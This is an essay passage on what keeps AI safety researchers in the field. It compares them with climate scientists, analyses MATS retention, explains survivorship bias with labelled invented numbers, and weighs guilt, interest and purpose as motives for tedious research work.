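Climate scientists are in some ways the closest match to AI safety researchers, because they study a danger to the whole world and watch governments respond slowly. In 2021 the journal Nature surveyed the 233 scientists who wrote a major United Nations climate report, and 92 replied. More than 60% of those who replied said that concern about climate change caused them anxiety, grief or other distress. They were all still doing the work, so distress doesn't drive everyone out, but the survey would have missed scientists who had already left the field.

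Head and Harada (2017), in *Keeping the Heart a Long Way from the Brain*, interviewed a small group of Australian climate scientists about how they coped. The scientists stressed the need to be dispassionate, pushed their feelings aside, made jokes, and switched off from work when they could. Head and Harada thought this emotional distance from the consequences of climate change helped the scientists carry on. Valentine might reply that they were hiding from their pain. But they were still doing climate science, and they don't seem to have needed constant fear to do it.

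### Who stays in AI safety

MATS, the training programme, reports that about 80% of its alumni remain in AI safety. This figure includes people living on a series of temporary grants as well as those with permanent jobs. About three-quarters of fellows now go on to an extension of 6 to 12 months. In one cohort of 18, only three people had found jobs at established organisations, while six were doing independent research and four were studying for PhDs. Some of the 80% have therefore shown that they can keep finding the next position, but not that they have settled into a career.

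Many alumni also finished recently, because the programme has grown fast. If the average person finished MATS two years ago, and the same share of those remaining leaves the field each year, 80% retention means that about 11% leave annually. At that rate, 57% would remain after five years and 33% after ten. Both figures are well below 80%, though they wouldn't be terrible for a demanding field.

We can't tell from the MATS figure whether guilty or curious people are more likely to stay. Curiosity has a disadvantage, because someone fascinated by neural networks can find equally fascinating and better-paid work making them more powerful. She might have a long, happy career there and contribute nothing more to safety. Van den Broeck and colleagues would still count her as a success for intrinsic motivation, because they measured how people were doing in their jobs.

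If distress drives people out, treating it might help keep them. Rethink Wellbeing runs groups in which participants support each other while learning methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, a treatment that helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Its operations lead says the programme could add 4 to 8 productive hours a week. This estimate comes from earlier groups of effective altruists and other ambitious altruists, rather than from people in AI safety. The operations lead cites no control group and doesn't explain how the hours were counted.

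Without a control group, ordinary recovery can look like a benefit of the programme. Suppose someone normally gets 30 productive hours from a week, but signs up during a slump when she is getting only 24. Once she recovers, she will report a gain of six hours even if the programme did nothing. To find out how much of the gain the programme caused, Rethink Wellbeing could let a random half of its applicants start at once, ask the other half to wait three months, and compare the two groups before the second one starts.

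### The people who are missing

Surveys of people who work in a field leave out those who have left, so they can make a damaging motive look good. Statisticians call this *survivorship bias*.

Suppose 100 people driven by guilt and 100 driven by interest join AI safety in the same year. Each year, 20% of the remaining guilt-driven people leave, compared with 10% of the interest-driven people. After five years, 33 guilt-driven people and 59 interest-driven people remain. The guilt-driven people who stayed are unusually tough and work 50 hours a week, while the interest-driven people work 42.

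By that point, guilt has driven out most of the original 100 guilty people, and the group contributes about 1,640 hours a week, compared with about 2,480 from the original 100 interested people. A survey of those who remain would still find that guilty people work 19% longer, and a newcomer who read it might wrongly conclude that she needs more guilt.

(The numbers are invented, and the bias could also run the other way. If interested people drift off to more entertaining work while guilty people stay, a survey of those still in the field would leave out many of curiosity's failures.)

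Personal accounts also tend to leave out people who quit. Someone who shared Cotra's sense of obligation but collapsed after 18 months and left to teach mathematics may never write about it. Even critics of guilt and fear as motives, such as Salamon, Soares and Valentine, stayed close enough to the community to publish on LessWrong.

Researchers could test which motives last by measuring people's motives when they arrive and later tracing everyone, including those who left, as Pelletier and his colleagues did with swimmers. Suppose 20% of people motivated by interest and 30% of those motivated by guilt leave within three years. A study would need about 590 newcomers, split equally between the two groups, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Somebody has already traced 647 fellowship alumni, so a study of this size is realistic if fellowship programmes start asking new fellows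 why they came.

### Dull but necessary work

The strongest argument for obligation as a motive is that some necessary work interests nobody. Somebody has to read hundreds of transcripts to check that an automatic grader marked them correctly, and curiosity won't keep most people going that long. Somebody also has to rerun old evaluations on every new model and answer government consultations before they close.

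Van den Broeck and colleagues give this argument some support. They found that identified motivation had a slightly stronger link with performance than interest did, and they suggest that believing in the work may matter more when tasks become tedious or stressful. They didn't test this explanation by comparing dull tasks with interesting ones.

Experiments on students have tested whether a sense of purpose sustains effort. In *Boring but Important*, Yeager and colleagues (2014) asked some students to think about how learning could help them contribute to the world. These students then worked longer on tedious arithmetic when they could have switched to games and videos. In another experiment, a single exercise of this kind raised school pupils' science and mathematics grades over the following months. Because the researchers changed the students' sense of purpose, the results are more than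 correlations.

People will also do dull work for a charity. Philanthropy Impact describes an experiment in which Michael Vlassopoulos and a colleague hired more than 300 students to type in details of books and articles. They compared higher bonuses with donations to a charity that each student chose. Donations raised output by about 13%, even when the amount was fixed and typing faster couldn't help the charity. Students with a fixed donation may have been in a better mood, or they may have felt they owed the researchers something, which would be slight evidence for obligation as a motive.

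But a few hours of typing is very different from a career, and most of this evidence supports caring about a goal one endorses, rather than guilt, as a motive. Yeager and colleagues didn't tell students that they would be bad people if they stopped, and introjected motivation (pressure from guilt or shame) didn't predict which swimmers would keep swimming for 22 months. So a researcher who believes the transcripts matter will probably keep going longer than one who is only curious about them, but there is no good evidence that a researcher driven by guilt will.

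Guilt is likely to work best on a dull task with a clear end. A researcher who has promised a colleague 50 checked transcripts by Thursday can finish them and stop feeling guilty. Nobody can finish preventing extinction, so if she feels guilty about that, she will start tomorrow's transcripts feeling just as bad.
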